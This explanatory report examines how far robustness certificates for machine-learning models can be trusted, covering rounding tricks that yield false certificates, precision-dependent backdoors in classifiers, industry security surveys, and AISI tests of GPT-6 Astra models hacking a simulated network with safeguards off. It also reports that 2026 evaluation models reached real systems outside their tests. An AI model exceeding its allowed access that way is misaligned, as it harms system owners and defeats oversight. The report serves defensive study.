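In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested how floating-point arithmetic affects a certifier whose code had been proved correct for networks with exact arithmetic. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. An attack on the certified test images found none at the radii that the certifier's developers had used.

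Murray then acted as a dishonest supplier who can set the model's parameters. Adding a huge constant in one layer and subtracting its effect in the next changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but causes large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, against 98.40% before, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

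Randomized smoothing has a similar problem. Its proof relies on the noisy copies of two nearby inputs being hard to tell apart, but rounding can leave traces of the original value in each copy. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier that exploits those traces. It had 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 3, although an attack within a distance of 1 succeeded on every picture. A supplier who knew the test pictures could build a model that behaves differently on them, a risk the paper compares to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the emissions test and changed their behavior during it. For the ordinary classifiers they tried, correcting for rounding made no substantial difference.

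A dishonest supplier can also hide a backdoor that depends on how the computer runs the model. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built a digit classifier that was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another classifier switched between the same two accuracies depending on whether a graphics processor handled one picture at a time or ten. They tested ten verifier set-ups against four kinds of backdoor, and every set-up missed at least two kinds.

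Rounding is therefore a minor concern for a model that the company trained itself, but a serious one for a model from somebody with a motive to cheat. Voráček and Hein's correction for rounding in smoothing adds almost no overhead for images. Murray's new certifier, which allows for rounding, rejected every certificate known to be false. It lowered the share of digits with a correct, certified label only from 95.4% to 95.2%, but for CIFAR-10 the share fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, or to 27.5% with extra measurements. The certifier can't certify any results if the network runs in 16-bit arithmetic, which many products use for speed.

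Verification tools also have ordinary bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a set of verification problems with hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reports a proof for any of them must be wrong. It exposed bugs in three established tools, including α,β-CROWN, which regularly wins the verification competition. A buyer can test a supplier's tool on the same problems. For smoothing, the random numbers also need checking. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, 2023) describes a tampered generator that passed the tests NIST suggests but made robustness look up to 81 times higher or lower than it was.

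Cullen and colleagues recommend open, shared certification code, following the example of OpenDP, a privacy software project that reviews both its code and the proofs behind it. Shared code would help with bugs, but the buyer would still have to run the certification in the same number format and on the same type of hardware as the product.

### Do the test results describe the inputs in use?

Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, so it does not show that the product certifies anything after release. Mangal and colleagues distinguish between training a model to be certifiable, certifying a test set, and certifying each input as it arrives. Only a system that does the last can abstain when an input has no certificate. A supplier may have done only the first two, in which case no customer's input has its own guarantee.

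The test set may also be small. Smoothing on ImageNet is usually tested on 500 images, which gives a certified accuracy of 49% a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A two-point lead over a competitor is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

Randomness in training can affect certification results more than the random choice of test images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. All ten were about 99.5% accurate. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, the models had certificates for an average of 54% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between models.

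This is close to a worst case. Le and Cao used ordinary training, which isn't designed to produce certifiable networks. They found the largest spread where the average was dropping steeply, from 82% at a budget of 0.006 to 22% at 0.008, so small differences between models had large effects. On pictures of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation was at most 12 points.

A supplier could respond by training many models and selling the best one. On the digits, models that did well on half of the test images also did well on the other half. On the Mars pictures, the correlation between the halves was as low as 0.31, which may be partly because each half had only 50 pictures. The low correlation is still reason enough to measure the chosen model again on new data. A company should also repeat the measurement after each retraining.

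An average certified radius can also hide inputs with very small radii. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) trained CIFAR-10 models after giving the wrong label to some training pictures that were close to the boundary between two classes. When 1% of the training set was altered this way, a smoothed model's average certified radius was 0.449 on ordinary pictures and 0.061 on the altered ones. The standard robustness score fell only from 66.1% to 65.2%. These pictures were chosen to be difficult, so the results are weak evidence about typical inputs, but an attacker can choose difficult inputs too. The buyer should ask for the spread of radii and for separate results on the inputs that matter most, such as each malware family.

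Finally, public test sets may not resemble the buyer's data. Cullen and colleagues note that the few datasets researchers rely on lack diversity, and that a radius of 2 means little unless you know how close together the real inputs are. If a harmless file and a malicious one are 1 apart, a certificate of radius 2 around either guarantees that the model gives both the same label, so it must get one of them wrong.

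### How far the charge of "security theater" holds

Within its assumptions, a certificate rules out even attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot do. Mangal and colleagues see certification as the way to end the cycle in which researchers publish defences and others break them.

A certificate is also easier to refute than a claim of accuracy under attack, because a single successful attack inside the certified radius would disprove it. Jung and Szyller point out that a claim of 50% accuracy under attack already allows for failures, so one more successful attack does not contradict it. When they tried to break the smoothed model's certificate, their attacks reversed the model's answer on 27% of the altered pictures whose wrong label it had learned, but never within the certified radius. They also found no violations for a model certified by bounding its outputs.

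Cullen and colleagues are right that a wrong label can have a certificate, and that the word "guarantee" encourages people to expect more than has been proved. They worry that users will then neglect other defences. This is plausible, but they infer it from how people present certificates and don't document a company that did so.

A system that abstains on uncertified inputs can rule out successful attacks within a known budget, so their claim that the only reliable information is the absence of a certificate is too strong. The example of the constant classifier is also weaker than it looks, because certified accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, and a useless classifier would score badly on both.

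Publishing a certificate's radius can help attackers, because it shows them which changes are too small to alter the model's prediction. The remedy is to leave the radius out of answers that outsiders can see. However, an attacker who has the model can calculate the radius anyway, and most certificates are already meant to hold against such an attacker.

The charge therefore applies to an advertisement that describes a system only as "provably robust", but not to a certificate that states its norm, radius and failure probability, provided attackers really are limited to changes within that radius. Few attackers are limited in this way. Someone who uploads a photo to a website can change it by any amount, and the certificate covers only changes within the radius.

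### A checklist applied to a sample claim

In this invented example, the operator of a website that receives a million photos a month wants to block banned ones automatically. A supplier offers a filter described as "provably robust to attack, with 60% certified accuracy". The operator asks for details.

| Question | Supplier's answer | What the buyer should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Are the certified labels correct? | 72% of test photos had a certificate, and 60% also had the right label | One certified label in six is wrong without any attack |
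| Which changes does the proof cover? | ℓ2 norm below 0.5, for 224 × 224 photos with brightness from 0 to 1 | It covers large changes to a few values, but not a change of one level to every value, or a small shift of the picture |
| How often may a certificate fail? | With probability 0.001 for each photo | Certifying every upload could produce up to 1,000 invalid certificates a month, so ask for 10⁻⁸ |
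| Is the certified program the one on sale? | The tests used 32-bit arithmetic, and the product uses 16-bit | The certificates are for a different program, so the supplier must repeat them on the product |
| Which inputs did the supplier test? | 500 photos from a public collection, with one trained model | The 60% has a margin of about 4 points, so test 2,000 recent uploads and several trained models |
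| What happens to each upload? | The filter gives a label but no certificate | No upload has a guarantee, so ask for a certificate on each one and a person to review the rest |
| How many photos would need review? | 28%, if uploads resemble the test photos | About 280,000 a month, which may cost more than the filter saves |

The buyer should reject the claim as worded. If the supplier repeats the tests on the actual product and gets the same figures, it could honestly write: "On 500 public test photos, the filter labelled 60% correctly and certified that no change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5 would alter those labels. Each certificate holds with 99.9% probability." Whether that is worth paying for depends on whether the website's attackers make changes that small.

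## How deployed security practice differs from the research

Few organisations appear ready to question a supplier that closely. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and only 3 of the 25 that gave a usable answer secured their machine-learning systems against attack. The figure is old, but later surveys don't give a reliable replacement.

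### What practitioners told researchers

Interviewers from Microsoft spoke to a developer and a security specialist at each of the 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, 22 worked in sensitive fields such as healthcare and banking, and none was a startup. The sample therefore favoured organisations with the money and motive to prepare. Even so, 22 of 25 wanted guidance and lacked the tools they needed (25 of 28 in the paper's introduction). Five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

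Some of the inaction came from misplaced trust. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries already resisted such attacks. Ten organisations bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to deal with robustness.

Each organisation also named the attack that would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning and four chose backdoors. Thirteen chose attacks that steal the model or reveal its training data, which robustness certificates do not address. Only two chose altered inputs, the subject of most certification research. (These counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.)

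In the talk *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021), also of Microsoft, reports that almost 90% of organisations in a recent survey were not equipped to protect their models. The survey probably draws on the same set of interviews, so it should not count as a second finding. Anderson adds that models outside dedicated security products received little security attention, while researchers had published more than 2,300 papers on attacks and defences in six years.

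A larger survey followed two years later. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, collected anonymous questionnaires from 139 practitioners, whom they found through their own contacts and online communities. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said that somebody had circumvented an AI system they worked with. Their descriptions show how few of these cases were clearly attacks on a model:

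| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion or poisoning | 5 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to the model | 6 |
| An ordinary attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Even these five cases are doubtful. Two concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. A third described job applicants who spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. One of the two poisoning cases was vague. In the other, staff at a partner company who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them, and they stalled or sabotaged the work. The threat model for the weekly malware detector excludes such attackers by assuming that outsiders cannot set labels.

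At another respondent's company, a badly configured filter caused one malware family to dominate the new training data, which made the malware model worse after retraining. From the accuracy figures alone, the company could easily have mistaken this for poisoning.

The most recent survey is much smaller. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. They report that people with a background in cybersecurity worried more about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. But they ran six statistical tests, and with the usual correction for that many, a result needs a p-value below 0.0083. Only the result for a background in privacy, at 0.001, meets that threshold; the two cybersecurity results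 had p-values of 0.017 and 0.035.

The best figures on organisations' security practice date from 2020 and 2022, before many companies gave language models access to email and other tools. They also cover machine-learning security in general, with little data on how many products use robustness certificates. One deployed system, Microsoft's antivirus product, has a related guarantee from its monotone models, but it has no radius and covers only one component.

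### Why few recorded incidents is weak reassurance

Half of the respondents surveyed by Grosse and colleagues thought an attack on their AI systems within a year was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17% thought it likely or very likely. When asked about the most pressing security challenges, before any particular attack was mentioned, respondents gave 35 answers about ordinary security problems such as access control and 21 about attacks on machine learning.

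This order of priorities was reasonable given what respondents could see, but some attacks on models are hard to notice. A company whose model had a backdoor like the one Severi and colleagues planted would honestly report no incident. Evasion is easier to discover because the malware eventually does damage, but the company may record only that its detector missed a file.

Newer reports describe both old and new weaknesses. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), an account of a study by Google's security business Mandiant, lists AI agents, supply chains, prompt injection and weak access controls among the things attackers exploit in companies' AI systems. Weak access controls have ordinary remedies, but no existing certificate covers an agent against prompt injection, which is an attack on the model.

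### The cheapest way past a model

Researchers usually study attackers who use a model's gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given low priority to defences against sophisticated ones. The position paper came out of a 2022 seminar on machine-learning security that opened with Kathrin Grosse's talk on practitioners' views.

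A phishing gang wants people to see its page and type in their passwords. It needs to fool a classifier only if the classifier would block the page, and any method that works is good enough. The gang's staff can blur a logo in a minute and see whether the page gets through. Building a substitute model and following its gradient would achieve the same result, but it takes skills they may not have.

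Real attackers cropped, masked or blurred images to evade the phishing-page detector described by Vassilev and colleagues. A practitioner in the 2022 survey described another case, in which users of a commenting system tried different comments to learn which ones the spam and abuse models caught, then shared what they learned.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them within larger pipelines. The company using the malware detector might have a list of known bad files, the classifier, a test machine and a team of analysts. An attacker who fools the classifier may still fail at the next stage. But a stolen administrator's password can let an attacker switch off the whole pipeline.

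The case is especially strong for systems that watch network traffic for intruders. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), outsiders normally cannot see such a model's gradients or query it, and dependencies between the features rule out many changes. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues as saying there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to hide an intrusion. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this field.

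The lack of evidence is inconclusive because a defender who finds an altered file usually cannot tell how the attacker chose the changes. An attacker can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who repeatedly tries random changes and keeps the best.

A certificate covers random changes as well as calculated ones, provided they stay within the certified radius, so it still applies when attackers don't use gradients. A better argument against certificates is the size of attackers' changes. Cropping a picture or packing a program usually exceeds any radius that researchers can certify, and attackers who don't care about subtlety have no reason to make smaller changes.

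### Measuring an attack by its cost

Research papers typically report how often an attack succeeds when the attacker can change the input only by a limited amount. A security team also needs to know whether anyone would find the attack worth carrying out. Participants in the 2022 seminar proposed measuring the queries, time and money an attack requires.

If an attacker can keep trying, the average price of one success is the price of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. In this invented example, an attacker has three ways to get a malicious file past the weekly detector:

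| Route | Queries | Time per attempt | Money per attempt | Chance of success | Money per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack the file with a bought tool | 0 | 1 hour | $50 | 20% | $250 |
| Edit the file repeatedly and query the detector | 20,000 | 2 days | $400 | 80% | $500 |
| Plant a backdoor through 20 accounts | 0 | 3 weeks | $2,000 | 50% | $4,000 |

A certificate that stopped every attack in the second row would not raise the attacker's costs, because packing is cheaper. If the company first improved its handling of packed files so that packing worked only 5% of the time, packing would cost $1,000 per success and editing would become the cheapest route at $500. The same certificate would then double the attacker's cost per success, from $500 to $1,000.

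The three measures need separate columns because a defence can change one without changing the others. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would lengthen the second attack from two days to 20 without making it more expensive. That might be enough if the company retrains the model every week and the attacker has to start over each time.

Cost estimates, unlike certificates, become outdated when the tools they are based on change, and AI is making some of those tools much cheaper.

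### What $168 buys

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the clearest recent figures. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network, the institute's hardest so far. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network had a threat model and had gone through a security design review, so its builders had followed the main steps of security by design.

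Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login for it. Its task was to recover the stored password hash of an administrator in the research department, which would give control of that department's Windows computers. It received the objective and no other guidance. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the results:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
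|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. This puts its true success rate under these conditions above 78%, with 95% confidence. The five hours in the headline is well below the median time.

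The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which are meant to block such requests in the public versions. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system responded to the intrusion. One of Windows' defences for stored passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error in a router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly, although AISI had meant them to break into the outer computers first.

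The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users, so it is a poor model of most companies. Real networks are not necessarily harder to attack, though, because they contain forgotten accounts and old equipment that this one did not.

Within those conditions, the result shows that a skilled intrusion into a hardened network can cost less than a day of a human specialist's time. It does not show the cost of attacking a model, because the goal was a password hash, and success did not require poisoning a training set or making a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. The $168 also excludes the cost of choosing a victim, getting initial access, avoiding defenders and profiting from the intrusion.

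### Does cheap intrusion make attacks on models more or less likely?

If AI makes intrusion easier but not evasion, attackers have even less reason to attack the model. But AI may also make attacking the model easier by writing malware variants, running thousands of queries, and opening accounts to submit poisoned files. Attackers choose between the two based on their relative difficulty, and AISI measured only intrusion.

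So far, evidence from real attacks supports the argument that attackers take the easiest route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though future versions may be quieter.

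More capable models also use basic attacks when those are enough. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. In most cases they used basic means such as exposed passwords, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. On AISI's network, where the easy routes were mostly closed, the models studied protocols and cryptography and built their own tools, so they were evidently capable of more sophisticated attacks than most of the other cases required.

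This suggests that attacks on models could become more common as companies fix their ordinary weaknesses, which AI is helping them do. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's head as saying that large suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. If companies close the old routes faster than attackers can use them, the model may become the easiest route left, though nobody has yet shown this happening.

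When servers are easy to break into, the assumptions behind certificates are also less likely to hold. An attacker who controls the company's servers can copy the detector, which gives them the white-box access that practitioners often dismiss as unrealistic. They could also alter all 50,000 training files instead of 1,000, or replace the finished model, and a poisoning certificate for 1,000 files would no longer apply. The certificate's guarantee therefore depends partly on protecting the training servers.

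Turning off the safeguards may soon matter less as well. In AISI's internal evaluations in 2025, models that anyone can download and modify were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in hacking ability. Later tests found smaller gaps, but they came before the latest jumps in ability, so the gap may have widened again.

### Why organisations rarely use these defences

Researchers and practitioners offer several explanations for low adoption. An obstacle can be real without being the reason that organisations stay away, so the table separates the two:

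| Explanation | Evidence that the obstacle exists | Evidence that it deters organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tools and knowledge | Strong for 2020: 22 of 25 organisations lacked tools | Fairly strong: they asked for guidance |
| Few recorded incidents | Five replies out of 139, some doubtful | Moderate: those who had seen an incident had more protections |
| Mismatched threat models | Strong: many real attackers make large, simple changes | Moderate: practitioners gave similar reasons for dismissing attacks |
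| Lost accuracy | Strong, from experiments | Weak: a few practitioners mentioned trade-offs |
| Computing cost | Strong, from experiments | None in these surveys |
| No rule requires certificates | Clear from the laws and standards | None yet |

Lack of knowledge is the explanation with the most direct evidence, but that evidence is six years old and covers every kind of defence, not just certificates. Better tools alone might lead companies to adopt simpler measures, such as logging or attack tests, but still not use certificates.

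Grosse and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their survey data and found that practitioners reported more protective measures, such as documentation and incident response plans, if their organisation had already experienced a circumvention or had used AI for longer, or if they expected an attack. Organisation size made no significant difference. Being attacked may lead companies to protect themselves, but companies with better monitoring may also notice more attacks, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations.

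When practitioners dismissed attacks, their reasons mostly concerned access. In 14 replies they dismissed poisoning because, they said, no outsider could reach the training data, and in 11 they dismissed evasion because no attacker could reach the inputs. That reasoning may be sound for a hospital that trains on its own clinical studies, but it would be a mistake for the malware detector's company, which trains on strangers' files and has to scan whatever attackers send. A company should therefore check who can reach its training data and inputs before adopting another industry's view of these attacks.

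Lost accuracy is a plausible reason to reject certified models, but it does not rule out every use. Few security companies could sell a detector that lost as much accuracy as the monotone ones Herzog and colleagues tested, and one practitioner in the 2022 survey named "achieving security guarantees while reducing false-positives" as a challenge. Microsoft made the loss acceptable by running its monotone models alongside ordinary ones.

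Certification by random deletion is far too slow for a program that must decide before a file opens, but a company can run it overnight on a sample of test files before a release. If speed were the only obstacle, certificates should be more common in pre-release tests than in live products, but none of these surveys compares the two.

The effect of regulation is also untested, because the AI Act's cybersecurity duties have not yet begun. Neither the Act nor the draft standard requires a robustness certificate, but a customer could require one by contract without waiting for regulation. There may be some interest in this. One engineer told Siva Kumar and colleagues that no system is immune to being fooled, but wanted to know a system's expected performance and the worst possible outcome. Certified accuracy provides part of this information, for attacks within a stated budget.
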